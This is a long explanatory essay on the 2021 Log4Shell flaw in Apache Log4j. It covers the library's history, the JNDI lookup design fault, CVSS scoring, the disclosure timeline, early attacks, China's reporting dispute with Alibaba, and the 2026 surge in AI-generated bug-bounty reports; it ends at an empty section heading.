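# The Log4Shell vulnerability and what it shows about unpatched software and the speed of AI-assisted attacks

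## Log4j and how one library came to be inside thousands of products

Log4j is a free software library that Java programs use to record what they do. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports open source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change. On 9 and 10 December 2021 the public learned of a flaw in version 2 of Log4j that let strangers run code on other people's servers. The flaw is officially identified as CVE-2021-44228 and nicknamed Log4Shell. Thousands of products contained Log4j, often without their makers' knowledge, so the flaw became an emergency for nearly every organisation with a network.

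The main official account of these events is the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). It was the first report of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), a US body that brought together government officials and private-sector experts. Over 90 days the Board consulted nearly 80 organisations and individuals, who all took part voluntarily.

Because participation was voluntary, the Board's evidence has gaps. An appendix lists Apple, VMware, Palo Alto Networks and Sonatype among the companies that declined or did not reply, and the Board acknowledges that makers of medical devices and home networking equipment may have had a different experience. The report's footnotes identify most interviewees only by role and type of employer. Its timeline is more reliable than its account of the damage, because the timeline rests largely on public records and Apache's written answers, while the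 account of the damage depends on what victims chose to report.

### What a logging library does

A log is a running list of events. When a visitor fails to sign in to an online shop, the shop's software may record the time, the account name the visitor typed and the kind of browser they used. Staff use these records to find out why a program crashed or who changed a record. Devopedia's introductory article *Apache Log4j* lists tracing a program's behaviour and performing audits as the usual purposes of logging. Some of the logged text comes from the visitor, so logging software routinely handles text from people the shop has no reason to trust.

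A library is ready-made code that programmers include in their own programs to do a particular job. To record an event with Log4j, a programmer adds a short instruction at the relevant point in the program and gives the event a severity level, from routine detail to fatal error. Log4j checks its configuration to determine whether to keep events of that level, adds details such as the time, and sends the result to a file, a screen or another computer. An operator who needs more detail to find a fault can change the configuration without changing the program.

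Programmers could write their own logging code, but they seldom do because reusing existing code saves work. David Nalley (2022), in *Responding to and Learning from the Log4Shell Vulnerability*, his statement to a US Senate committee as Apache's president, described projects like Log4j as reusable building blocks that spare each company from solving the same problem again. He mentioned storage management software, virtualisation software and the video game Minecraft among the products that used Log4j. If each company had written its own logging code, that code would have had flaws too, probably more of them. But those flaws would have differed from one company to the next, whereas a flaw in a shared library is present in every product that uses it.

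Log4j also had a long time to spread. It dates from 1999, and Apache first released it in 2001. JAVAPRO's *The long history of log4j* (2025) credits Apache's permissive licence with encouraging wide adoption. The licence lets a company put Apache code into a product it sells without paying a fee or publishing its own code. Version 2, a redesign incompatible with the first, appeared in 2012 and reached general release in 2014. The project ended support for version 1 in 2015, but many users were still running it when Log4Shell became public six years later.

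### Direct and transitive dependencies

A dependency is software that another program needs to run. Suppose a company sells appointment software to clinics. Its programmers want patients to be able to search for a doctor, so they add a free search component. The component's makers had chosen Log4j to record errors. When the company assembles its product, an automated tool reads the component's list of requirements, fetches Log4j from a public repository and adds it to the product.

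Log4j is a direct dependency of the search component, whose makers specified it, and a transitive dependency of the appointment software, which includes it only through another component. Nobody at the company chose Log4j, and its name may appear nowhere in the code that the company's programmers wrote. The clinics bought a finished product and know even less about what it contains. Real dependency chains can be several links longer.

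A fix has to pass down the same chain. After Apache corrects Log4j, the makers of the search component may have to update it before the appointment company can update its own product. The clinic stays exposed until it installs that product update.

Indirect use was common. Snyk, which sells tools for finding vulnerable components, reported that about 60% of the Java projects it monitored that used Log4j did so only through another dependency. Those projects are not a random sample of software, and Snyk had a commercial interest in the finding, but the experience of large firms is consistent with it. On 9 December, GitHub (2021) had to start investigating where its own products and systems used the library, and it found that GitHub Enterprise Server was affected.

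### The people who maintain it

The Apache Software Foundation hosts more than 350 projects and employs nobody to develop them. Its *Log4j Support* page, from a release before the flaw was discovered, says that contributors work on tasks their employers assign, on their own initiative for their employers' benefit, or in their free time. None of the committers (people who can change the code) on Log4j and its sister projects was paid directly for that work. A user who wanted a problem solved could submit a fix, hope that a committer took an interest, or sponsor one to do the work.

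Christian Grobmeier, one of the maintainers, told The Record in *The Apache Log4j team talks about the Log4Shell patching process* that he first looked into Apache some twenty years earlier because he was curious about who wrote the software he used every day. He started on a different Apache library and later moved to Log4j. Piotr Karwasz, who now heads Apache's logging projects, says in *Lessons from Log4Shell* that in December 2021 the maintainers still built releases on their own machines, using a process that only a handful of people understood. The team has since automated its builds, but two active maintainers still do most of the work on Log4j.

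The Cyber Safety Review Board judged that volunteer communities lack the resources to have experts audit their code, and called for sustained financial support. But Grobmeier doubted that better funding would necessarily have caught this flaw, and wanted more of the companies that use Log4j to help develop it. The two positions are closer than they sound, because either Apache or an employer has to pay for an expert's time.

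At the Senate hearing in February 2022, Senator Alex Padilla raised the problem of free riders, companies that profit from open source software and give nothing back. Nalley replied that Apache does not require companies that use its software to contribute, and that it sees wide use as fulfilling its mission. He expected "enlightened self-interest" to lead companies to contribute, and said that contributions to security auditing were already rising.

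### Why nobody has a list of users

Because of the same openness, Apache could not directly warn the people at risk. Anyone can download Log4j without an account, a payment or a signature. Asked at the hearing how many products used it, Nalley said that users enter into no contract and need not tell Apache how, where or on what scale they use the library. "It is unknowable by me," he said, in the transcript that the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs published in 2023. This is normal for open source software. Without a list of users like the owner records a car maker uses in a recall, Apache could only publish an announcement and hope that the right people read it.

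The Apache Software Foundation did not always know where Log4j was used. In June 2021 it announced on Twitter that Log4j powered Ingenuity, NASA's experimental helicopter on Mars. After Log4Shell became news, NASA said the helicopter did not use Log4j, and Apache conceded that it had been misinformed, Gizmodo reported.

Download counts are the closest substitute for a list of Log4j's users. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported 28.6 million downloads in a three-month period between August and November 2021, which made Log4j the 252nd most popular component, and found that almost 7,000 open source projects depended on it by mid-December. These figures come from *Log4Shell By the Numbers* by Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, the public repository from which most Java software gets its components. Sonatype's ranking covers 7.1 million items. Sonatype gives the download period as four months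 rather than three, which would make the average about 230,000 downloads a day instead of 310,000.

Neither number measures how many computers ran Log4j. A company's build system may fetch the same file many times, which inflates the download count, while a single download can end up in a product that thousands of customers install. The 7,000 projects are all open source, so the count leaves out commercial products that contain Log4j, such as the appointment software in the example above. Dependency lists also miss some copies. Sonatype found that 783 other projects had copied the code at the centre of the flaw. The figures do show that Log4j was among the most heavily used Java components in the world before most people outside programming had heard of it.

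Sonatype's data also show that users were slow to move to new versions. The most popular Log4j release in late 2021 was 2.11.2, from February 2019, although newer ones were free to download. Log4j is still heavily used. Sonatype counted nearly 300 million downloads in 2025, according to ITPro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on*.

### Terms for flaws, attacks and fixes

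A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can take advantage of. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a correction that removes the vulnerability, and patching a library usually means replacing it with a new version.

Some vulnerabilities only let an attacker crash a program. Log4Shell belongs to one of the most serious kinds, remote code execution, which lets an attacker run code of their choosing on someone else's computer over a network. The attacker may then be able to read data, install further malicious software or move on to other machines.

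Security specialists also sort flaws by timing. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists. An n-day is one they exploit after the fix or the details of the flaw have become public, and the same flaw can be first one and then the other. Attackers use n-days because many systems go without the fix for months or years, and because the fix itself can help them. A skilled person can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the developers changed and therefore what was wrong. The Cyber Safety Review Board cites a case from May 2022 in which attackers had done this with updates from VMware, a maker of virtualisation software, within 48 hours of their release.

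A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies a flaw in a shared public catalogue, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one. It consists of a year and a serial number. MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the catalogue, authorises some organisations, including Apache, to assign numbers for flaws in their own software. Apache assigned CVE-2021-44228 itself.

A vulnerability's identification number doesn't indicate its severity, which is scored separately under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), up to a maximum of 10.0. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database gave Log4Shell a 10.0 because an attack was simple to carry out and required no prior access rights or action by a user.

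Some organisations used CVSS scores in December 2021 to judge how much risk they faced. The Board pointed out that a CVSS score describes the flaw but doesn't account for where an organisation has it. Log4Shell scored 10.0 whether it was on a public server full of patient records or a test machine with no internet connection.

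## The feature that caused the flaw, 2013 to 2021

Woonsan Ko, a Log4j user, wrote the code behind Log4Shell. On 17 July 2013, in *Lookup support for JNDI resources?* (2013), Ko asked the project's mailing list for help making each web application on a server write to its own log file. Log4j could already choose a log file by looking up a value, but it could not look one up through the Java Naming and Directory Interface (JNDI), as Logback, another Java logging library, could. JNDI lets Java programs fetch data or objects by name, including from other computers.

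The existing method required programmers to add code to label each thread, one of the parallel strands of work inside a program, and JNDI would remove that need. Ralph Goers (2013), one of Log4j's developers, replied the same day that the addition "should be easy to do" and suggested that Ko file a formal request and, if possible, supply the code.

Ko filed the request, *JNDI Lookup plugin support*, with a 17-kilobyte patch. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the Log4j team reviewed the patch and accepted it on 18 July, one day after Ko's first message, for release in version 2.0-beta9.

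Ko had asked for JNDI lookups "in the configuration", the settings an administrator controls. But Log4j also carried out lookups it found in the text of log messages, which can come from anyone. Neither Ko's request nor Goers's reply mentions messages or security. The feature was in version 2 at its general release in 2014 and was still there in late 2021.

### How logged text could run code

A lookup is a placeholder that Log4j replaces with a value. An administrator might use one to add the Java version or the computer's name to every log entry. This is harmless when the administrator writes the placeholder. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* that Log4j applied the same substitution to everything it logged, including untrusted text.

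JNDI made this dangerous because the name in a JNDI lookup can include the address of another computer. Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues (2022), in *The Race to the Vulnerable*, describe how an attack on a web server worked. Applied to the online shop from the previous section, the steps are:

1. An attacker sends the shop a request in which one field, such as the description of the visitor's browser, contains a JNDI lookup. The lookup names a computer that the attacker controls.
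2. The shop's software passes the field to Log4j, as it does for every visitor.
3. Log4j recognises the lookup and hands it to JNDI.
4. JNDI contacts the attacker's computer and receives a Java object that the attacker has prepared.
5. Java loads the object and runs its code inside the shop's software, with whatever access to data and other systems that software has.

For this to work, the application had to contain an affected version of log4j-core, the part of Log4j that does the logging. It had to log text that an outsider could influence, with message lookups switched on. The server also had to be able to connect to the attacker's computer, which is why some organisations responded by blocking outgoing traffic.

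Java itself had to allow code from a remote address. Older versions did so by default, but Oracle changed the default in releases from late 2018 onwards. Singh and colleagues write that Java's default settings allowed it at the time of disclosure, which is true only of the older versions. Many servers still ran those versions, and updating Java alone was not a full defence.

Most of these conditions were ordinary. Software routinely logs what visitors send, and many servers can open connections to the internet.

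Apache Logging Services' *Security*, the project's page of known flaws, lists the affected versions as 2.0-beta9 up to, but not including, 2.15.0, the first corrected release. Version 1 of Log4j has no lookups, so organisations still running that unsupported version escaped Log4Shell itself, although some configurations had a related flaw that also involved JNDI.

### A design fault

Many flaws that allow remote code execution are memory errors. In these, a program reads or writes outside the space reserved for a piece of data, often because a programmer misjudged its length, and an attacker uses the error to replace the program's instructions. Java's built-in checks normally prevent this.

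In Log4Shell, Log4j replaced a placeholder, JNDI fetched an object and Java loaded it. Each step was an intended function, and no memory error was involved. The flaw was that text from untrusted sources could trigger these steps. Singh and colleagues therefore call it an architectural design limitation rather than a conventional implementation bug.

The Board describes the technical cause slightly differently, as a failure to validate JNDI requests properly. The design seems the better explanation, because a library that validates its lookups still follows instructions from strangers and depends on the validation having no gaps. Validation would still have helped, for example by restricting which computers a lookup could contact. Apache's developers worked on both problems in late November 2021, proposing one change to stop Log4j carrying out lookups in messages by default and another to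 restrict the connections that JNDI could make.

Attackers often have to tailor an exploit for a memory error to a particular version of a program, and the exploit may crash the program instead of taking control of it. Log4Shell relied on functions that worked as their developers had intended, so attackers could use the same basic method against very different products.

### Why the flaw scored 10.0

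CVSS calculates a flaw's base score from eight factors. Apache Logging Services publishes the following values for Log4Shell, which are the worst possible for all eight.

| Factor | Value | Meaning for Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The attacker can be anywhere that can reach the system over a network. |
| Attack complexity | Low | The attack needs no special circumstances and works repeatedly. |
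| Privileges required | None | The attacker needs no account on the system. |
| User interaction | None | Nobody has to open a file or click on a link. |
| Scope | Changed | The damage can extend beyond the vulnerable component. |
| Confidentiality | High | The attacker can read the data. |
| Integrity | High | The attacker can alter the data. |
| Availability | High | The attacker can stop the system working. |

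CVSS combines the first four factors into a figure for how easy the flaw is to exploit, about 3.9 for Log4Shell. The last three, adjusted for scope, give an impact figure of about 6.0. Because the scope is "changed", the formula multiplies the sum of the two figures by 1.08. The result is about 10.7, which the standard caps at 10.0.

Two other entries on Apache's page show how much a single factor can change the score. A related Log4j flaw that Apache disclosed days later worked only in certain non-default configurations, so its attack complexity is rated high. Its other seven values match Log4Shell's, and it scores 9.0. The rating for a 2018 flaw in log4net, a sister library for Microsoft's .NET platform, differs from Log4Shell's only in its unchanged scope, and that flaw scores 9.8.

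None of the eight factors measures how many systems contain the flaw, which was the main reason that Log4Shell became a worldwide emergency.

### Earlier warnings about JNDI

Researchers had warned about JNDI and related Java techniques for years before anyone reported Log4Shell. The Board lists four examples:

- In 2015 Chris Frohoff and Gabriel Lawrence showed how attackers could run code on a computer through deserialisation, the process of rebuilding Java objects from stored or transmitted data.
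- At the Black Hat security conference in 2016, Alvaro Muñoz and Oleksandr Mirosh demonstrated that attackers could run code of their choosing by means of JNDI lookups.
- In 2017 Moritz Bechler examined open source libraries that convert Java objects into data and back, and described ways to abuse JNDI through them.
- In 2019 Michael Stepankin investigated how an attacker could use JNDI to make a program deserialise untrusted data.

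The 2016 presentation came closest to Log4Shell. It covered the second half of the attack, in which a program looks up a name the attacker chose and receives code in return. The weakness applied to any program that let outsiders choose the name. Hiesgen and colleagues explain that Log4j extended it by letting attackers reach JNDI through logged messages.

Someone would have had to connect the two, and there was little to prompt them. A researcher looking for programs that pass outside input to JNDI would naturally start with software that uses directories, such as sign-in systems. Few people would expect a logging library to contact other computers because of the text it was recording. Many of the programmers who used Log4j did not know that it carried out lookups in messages.

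In 2017 Apache fixed a flaw that allowed remote code execution through a Log4j component that receives log events from other applications. Marcio Almeida de Macedo, of the Australian telecoms company Telstra, had found the flaw, which involved deserialisation, the subject of the 2015 warning. So at least one security specialist had looked closely at Log4j with this kind of attack in mind, but the JNDI lookup remained for another four years. Muñoz contributed details of a Log4j flaw only in December 2021, after Log4Shell was public.

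### Whether a review could have found it

The Board concluded that a focused review could have found the problem in 2013 if the reviewer had enough experience with JNDI's security implications. The volunteers who ran the project had no resources for such a review. Apache's developers told the Board that automated security testing would not have caught the flaw, though an extensive code audit might have. The Board added that the developers might not have introduced it if they had been trained in secure coding. An unnamed technology company suggested that design reviews and threat models (written accounts of who might attack a system and how) might have prevented it.

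The developers' view of automated testing is plausible. A test can only detect a flaw that produces some sign of misbehavior, such as a crash or a wrong result. When Log4j carried out a JNDI lookup in a message, it did what it was programmed to do. A tester would first have had to decide that a log message should never cause a network connection, and anyone who had thought of that rule would already have understood the flaw.

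An expert review would have been less likely to catch the flaw in 2013 than in later years. The team accepted Ko's patch three years before the Black Hat presentation, so a reviewer would have had to work out much of the danger independently. A cautious reviewer could still have objected to letting a stranger's text start a network connection, without knowing exactly how an attacker would use it. From August 2016 the method was public, and an auditor could have searched Log4j for uses of JNDI and checked where the lookup names came from. Anyone could read Log4j's code throughout this period, but finding the flaw also required a reviewer with the right knowledge and a reason to look.

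The Board also noted that if someone had found the flaw in a published version before November 2021, the community would still have had to respond in much the same way. This is true of a discovery in 2020 but less convincing for one in 2013 or 2014, because the Board also describes Log4j's use growing significantly in the years after its release. A reviewer who had stopped the patch in July 2013 would have prevented the emergency.

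Apache's current threat model separates settings, which the operator controls, from the content of log messages, which it treats as untrusted. Nobody raised this distinction in 2013. The model also assumes that attackers will send text resembling Log4j lookups. Under these rules, Ko's request for JNDI lookups in the configuration might still have been acceptable, but allowing the same lookups in messages would not have been.

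### Money for the maintainers

Some money for open source security was already available when the Board called for more. In February 2022 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, launched a project called Alpha-Omega to help maintainers find and fix unknown flaws in 10,000 commonly used projects.

On 14 December 2023, two years after Log4Shell, Apache Logging Services' *Blog* announced support for Log4j's maintainers from the Sovereign Tech Fund, a programme backed by the German government that pays for work on widely used open source software. In August 2024 the project announced a bug bounty programme, which pays people who report genuine flaws. The Sovereign Tech Agency, the fund's parent body, finances it.

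In 2025 Samuli Leinonen reported through the programme that Log4j did not properly check the identity of the computer it was sending logs to over an encrypted connection. An attacker in the right position on the network might have intercepted the logs. The affected versions start with 2.0-beta9, the release that introduced JNDI lookups, so the flaw had been there for about twelve years. It was far less serious than Log4Shell, with a severity score of 6.3, but it supports the Board's view that paying people to look for flaws can uncover some that ordinary use does not. It doesn't settle Grobmeier's doubt about whether more money would have caught Log4Shell.

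### AI-assisted reports in 2026

The bounty also attracted many poor reports. Piotr Karwasz (2026) writes in *Addressing AI-slop in security reports* that the programme received 32 reports between July 2024 and November 2025, which led to three published vulnerabilities. It then received 17 in December, 20 in January and 13 in February, raising the average from about two a month to about 17.

Karwasz wrote that most reports since 2024 showed signs of AI assistance and that the recent ones were overwhelmingly AI-generated. He estimated that perhaps one in twenty described a real issue, even a minor one. Over the same three months, users opened only about 20 ordinary bug reports against Log4j. Because the maintainers gave security reports the highest priority, the surge took up a disproportionate share of their volunteer time. Karwasz compared it to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker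 overwhelms a system with requests.

He proposed quickly sorting reports into serious and questionable ones and giving only the serious ones immediate priority. The rest might wait weeks or months. He planned to spend no more than 20% of his Log4j time on these reports. A genuine report that is badly written or generated by AI could end up in the slow queue. With so few active maintainers, though, reading every report with equal care would also delay the response to a real emergency.

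The one-in-twenty estimate may be somewhat low. It implies two or three genuine issues among the 50 winter reports, whereas Apache's security page lists six Log4j flaws with 2026 numbers, though some of those may have arrived later or by another route. All six are of medium severity, and none lets an attacker run code. Most can cause Log4j to lose log records or produce malformed ones. Apache credits Leinonen with the original report of one of the six flaws, and six other people with finding it independently.

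The most alarming claim came on 24 August 2026, when a researcher publicly reported remote code execution in Log4j and compared it to earlier high-profile Log4j flaws. Field Effect's *New research raises questions around Log4j 2 LogEvent deserialization* (2026) explains that the finding applied only to applications that receive log events from other systems as Java objects and rebuild them. Most organisations handle their logs as text and were not exposed. Other researchers reproduced the behaviour, but Apache closed the report, arguing that the danger came from accepting untrusted Java objects.

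Apache already held this position. On 4 May, *Add threat model and FAQ entry about deserialization* (Karwasz, 2026) had added the subject to the project's published rules, which make the application that rebuilds the objects responsible for checking that they come from a trusted source. The finding still mattered to the few organisations with such applications, but an attacker could not exploit it merely by getting text into a log, which was what had made Log4Shell so dangerous. Sonatype's *A Reported Log4j RCE Is More Complicated Than It Looks* treats the episode as an example of the gap between technical possibility and practical risk, and of how AI is changing the disclosure of flaws.

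AI tools have produced better results when Apache has run them itself. Its security page credits the foundation with finding nine flaws in 2026 in log4net, a different library from Log4j. It found six with Claude Security and three with Anthropic OSS Scanner, both made by the AI company Anthropic. In all nine, text or other data from an outsider could corrupt, hide or suppress log records. Several affect versions as far back as 1.2.9. Each has a severity score of 5.3, well below Log4Shell's, but the findings show that AI tools can now help a project check how its logging code handles text from outsiders. Log4j's volunteers could not obtain that kind of review in 2013.

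## Discovery and disclosure, 24 November to 10 December 2021

Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, part of the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba, reported Log4Shell to Apache by email on 24 November 2021. Chen wrote that the vulnerability "has a major impact", according to Bloomberg's *Inside the Race to Fix a Potentially Disastrous Software Flaw*.

Chen sent the email to Apache's security team and to the private mailing list of the committee that runs its logging projects. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the email contained a description of the problem, a pointer to the vulnerable code, screenshots and a proof of concept, which is a small demonstration that an attack works. Gary Gregory, one of the maintainers, told Bloomberg that some of the team were surprised by "just how bad it was".

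Chen was following coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it and keeps the details private until they have done so. The details of this flaw became public on 9 December, about a day before Apache announced the corrected version.

### From the report to the release

The main dates come from the Board and from a timeline that an Apache spokesperson gave the press in December 2021, reported in TechTarget's *Critical Log4j flaw exploited a week before disclosure* (2021). In the table, a "release candidate" is a nearly finished version that developers publish for checking before the official release.

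| Event | Date given by the Board | Date given by Apache's spokesperson |
|---|---|---|
| Chen reports the flaw | 24 November | 24 November |
| Apache accepts the report and reserves a CVE number | – | 25 November |
| Developers propose two code changes in public | 29 and 30 November | – |
| Developers add the fix to Log4j's code | 5 December | 4 and 5 December |
| Apache produces the first release candidate | 6 December | 7 December |
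| Apache makes further fixes and a second release candidate | – | 8 December |
| Chen warns Apache of a post on WeChat | 9 December | – |
| Apache releases version 2.15.0 | 10 December | 9 December |

The spokesperson warned that the dates could be off by a day either way because of time zones. The time difference probably explains the two release dates, since the evening of 9 December in the United States was already 10 December in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which the Board uses for its exact times.

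Time zones don't explain every difference. Bloomberg dates Chen's warning about WeChat, a Chinese messaging and publishing service, to 8 December. The Board says Apache received it at 14:06 UTC on 9 December, when it was the 9th in both China and the United States. Bloomberg also says the fix came about 20 hours after the warning. Apache published its advisory 19 hours and 17 minutes after the time the Board gives, so the Board's date is probably right.

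Alibaba Cloud's *Security Advisory on Apache Log4j 2 RCE Vulnerability (CVE-2021-44228)* (2021) dates the company's report to 9 December, though the company made it on 24 November. The later date may refer to its first public notice. The advisory also says that Alibaba Cloud's team found the first release candidate still vulnerable, so anyone who had installed it early was still at risk.

On 9 December, BoundaryX, a Chinese cybersecurity company, published a WeChat post with a partly blacked-out screenshot of a working exploit. Chen emailed Apache the link and wrote that security chat groups were already discussing the details. Bloomberg reports that Chen promised Alibaba would keep the flaw secret until the official release and added, "Please hurry up". Nineteen minutes after the email arrived, an anonymous researcher posted a link to exploit code on Twitter.

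Apache released the fix earlier than planned after receiving Chen's warning and seeing reports on Twitter that attacks had begun. *CVE-2021-44228* (Goers, 2021) announced the flaw to a public security mailing list at 09:23 UTC on 10 December and rated it critical. The same day, Apache published the CVE entry and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) urged organisations to upgrade or apply mitigations.

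### Why Apache did not use an embargo

An embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw's details private until a fix is ready. It may include the makers of affected products, who can then prepare their own updates for release on the same day as the original fix. Apache's leaders told the Board that Log4j was too widely used for this to be practical.

Their reasoning was sound, but only up to a point. Apache had no list of Log4j's users, so it could only have guessed which companies to tell. Telling a few would have left thousands of others exposed, and someone would almost certainly have leaked the news if Apache had told thousands. The Board accepts that embargoes may not be practical when many parties have to act.

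The developers worked on the fix in Log4j's public code repository, as they did with any other change, although Apache could have kept the work private without involving the product makers. Anyone could read the proposals of 29 and 30 November and the developers' discussion of the second, which restricted JNDI's connections. The entry in Apache's public issue list, *Limit the protocols JNDI can use and restrict LDAP*, classed the change as a "Bug" of "Major" priority and described the restrictions without mentioning an attack. A reader who knew the 2016 research on JNDI might still have guessed why the restrictions were needed.

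The repair was therefore visible for about ten days before Apache warned users. During that time, an attacker who understood the changes could have worked out the flaw, while most users had no reason to suspect a problem and no official release to install.

The Board suggested that projects that develop code in the open may need to issue advisories and start the wider response when they publish a fix. Doing so on 30 November would have reduced attackers' head start over users, but it would also have alerted many more attackers to the flaw before a tested version was available. The maintainers could instead have prepared the fix in private and published the code, the release and the advisory together. Fewer people could then have checked the fix, a real drawback for a small team, but attackers could not have studied it before the release.

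It is not certain that anyone learned of the flaw from the public fix. BoundaryX's post shows that the company had examined the first release candidate by 9 December, and the Board called it a "reasonable hypothesis" that the company, or someone connected with it, had discovered the flaw there. The Board could not verify this, and BoundaryX did not answer its request for information. The company could also have heard about the flaw first and then read the code to understand it.

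Chen's warning is consistent with both explanations. Chen wrote that some researchers already "have the vulnerability" but, in the passages Bloomberg quotes, did not explain how they got it. If the Board's hypothesis is correct, people took about three days to develop a working exploit from the release candidate. AI agents can now help with this kind of analysis.

### Activity on 1 and 2 December

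Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, wrote on Twitter on 11 December that the earliest evidence the company had found of a Log4j exploit dated from 04:36 UTC on 1 December. He concluded that the exploit had been "in the wild" at least nine days before disclosure, but said Cloudflare had seen no mass exploitation until then. Cisco Talos (2021), the network equipment maker's threat research group, reported attacker activity from 2 December.

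The Record's *Log4Shell attacks began two weeks ago, Cisco and Cloudflare say* (2021) described these sightings as the first attacks and advised security teams to check their networks for signs of a break-in since the start of December. TechTarget compared Log4Shell with flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server that attackers had also exploited before a fix was released earlier that year.

Cloudflare later gave a more cautious account of what it had seen. Graham-Cumming and Martinho, in *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure and evolution of evasion*, report three requests within 38 minutes on 1 December, the first at 03:58 UTC. They call these "limited testing" in one place and attempted exploitation or scanning in another. Cloudflare saw nothing more until 14:34 UTC on 9 December, nine minutes after the post on Twitter.

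Cisco's statements about when attacks began were inconsistent. Talos, its threat intelligence group, reported "attacker activity" on 2 December but did not describe it, and also mentioned unverified reports from 1 December. In another post, Cisco said exploitation was first detected on 9 December.

The Board's earliest case came from an unnamed technology services company. The company observed activity over two days beginning on 1 December, and judged it consistent with someone testing the demonstration that Chen had sent to Apache. The dates match those of Cloudflare and Talos, so all three may have seen parts of the same activity, but the Board does not make that connection.

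The phrase "consistent with testing" doesn't identify the tester. Chen or a colleague could have been checking how widely the flaw worked, someone at Apache could have been trying out the demonstration, or an outsider could have obtained it. Hiesgen and colleagues point out that Cloudflare's first sighting came one day after a developer opened the public proposal of 30 November, so an outsider could also have worked out an attack from the code. A handful of requests followed by a week of silence looks more like testing than a criminal campaign, since criminals with such an exploit would have had a strong incentive to use it widely before a fix appeared. An intelligence agency, however, might have used it against only a few targets.

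The Board examined classified and unclassified government information as well as industry data, and found no further evidence that anyone, including attackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, had used the exploit before 9 December. This is the best evidence available that there was no earlier campaign, but only a few people knew what to look for before that date, so investigators depended on whatever records companies had happened to keep. Talos advised organisations to search back at least several weeks for this reason.

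### Whether Log4Shell was a zero-day

Cloudflare (2021) was already calling Log4Shell a "0-day attack" on 10 December, the day before Prince reported the earlier traffic.

Log4Shell counts as a zero-day, meaning that attacks came before a fix, regardless of what happened on 1 December. Exploit code was public by 14:25 UTC on 9 December, Cloudflare recorded an attempt to use it nine minutes later, and Apache learned of attacks from Twitter before it released version 2.15.0. Attackers had a working exploit for several hours, at most about 19, while users had no official fix. Log4Shell became an n-day once the fix was released, and the much larger wave of attacks came after that.

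For nearly all users, a fix became available only when Apache released one, although Log4j's public code had contained a fix since 5 December. Few organisations build their own copy of a library from unfinished code, and nobody had told them that they needed to.

The events of 1 December matter more for measuring time to exploit, the interval between a flaw's disclosure and its first known exploitation. For Log4Shell, this is about minus eight days if the three requests to Cloudflare count as exploitation, and nine minutes if they were tests. The Board's evidence favours nine minutes. Prince's figure of at least nine days differs from the eight in Cloudflare's later post only because disclosure can be dated to 10 December, when Apache published its advisory, or to the day before.

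### China's reporting rule and the dispute over Alibaba

Chen's report to Apache later caused trouble for Alibaba in China. Rules that took effect there in September 2021 require companies to report flaws in their own network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of discovery. If the flaw is in another supplier's component, the company must also notify that supplier immediately, according to the law firm Garrigues' *China sets new rules security vulnerability network products*.

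The rules required Alibaba to tell Apache about the flaw, and it did. It was unclear whether Alibaba also had to tell the ministry. Shen writes in *Apache Log4j bug* that the rules oblige companies to report flaws in their own software but only encourage them to report flaws in other people's. Log4j belonged to Apache. However, the Board reasoned that the obligation would have covered any Alibaba products containing Log4j, which would have made the report due on 26 November. The Chinese government told the Board that Alibaba reported the flaw on 13 December, 17 days after that deadline.

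On 22 December Chinese media reported that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing cyber threat information. The ministry published no statement about the suspension. Reuters' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud* relied on the newspaper 21st Century Business Herald, which cited a ministry notice. Ma (2021), in *MIIT suspends Alibaba Cloud as cybersecurity partner*, cited "sources close to the ministry". Data Center Dynamics' *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspends Alibaba Cloud partnership* added that the ministry had learned of the flaw from a third party.

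Alibaba Cloud came close to confirming the reports. In a statement the next day, it said that its engineer had contacted Apache "according to industry norms", but that the company had not at first realised how severe the flaw was and had not shared the information in time. Shen reports that the company promised to improve its compliance but mentioned neither the ministry nor a suspension. Chen's first email had warned Apache that the flaw had a major impact, which is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that it did not realise the severity. Chen may have understood this before the company's managers did.

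Even if the suspension took place as reported, it may not have been a penalty under the two-day rule. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found the legal basis unclear. An anonymous source told the think tank that the ministry had more likely relied on a clause in Alibaba's contract for the information-sharing platform, but the think tank thought the rule's text seemed to apply equally well.

The Board asked the Chinese government about the matter, and an attaché at its Washington embassy gave a spoken statement on the ministry's behalf on 7 July 2022. The attaché said that Alibaba's work in finding the flaw and reporting it to the software's provider was "worthy of recognition", and that China encourages companies to notify providers promptly. The attaché did not mention a suspension and would not answer further questions. The Board concluded that it could not verify why the ministry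 had imposed any sanction.

One of the Board's two concerns about the Chinese rules was that the two-day deadline could tell the Chinese government about serious flaws before a fix was available, giving it time to exploit them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states that China's Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’* describes a later Atlantic Council report that reached a similar conclusion. These are American accounts of how the system works in general. If the date of 13 December is correct, Alibaba reported Log4Shell to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology three days after Apache released the fix, so its report gave the government no head start.

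The other concern was that punishing Alibaba would deter researchers from reporting flaws to the people who can fix them. The Board judged that Chen had acted responsibly and feared a "chilling effect" on future reports, but it did not claim that researchers were already holding back. Alibaba Cloud's promise suggests that companies in China might keep notifying software makers while taking more care to tell the ministry on time. That would avoid the second problem but make the first one worse. The two-day rule is still in force, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*.

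## The first weeks of attacks, December 2021 and January 2022

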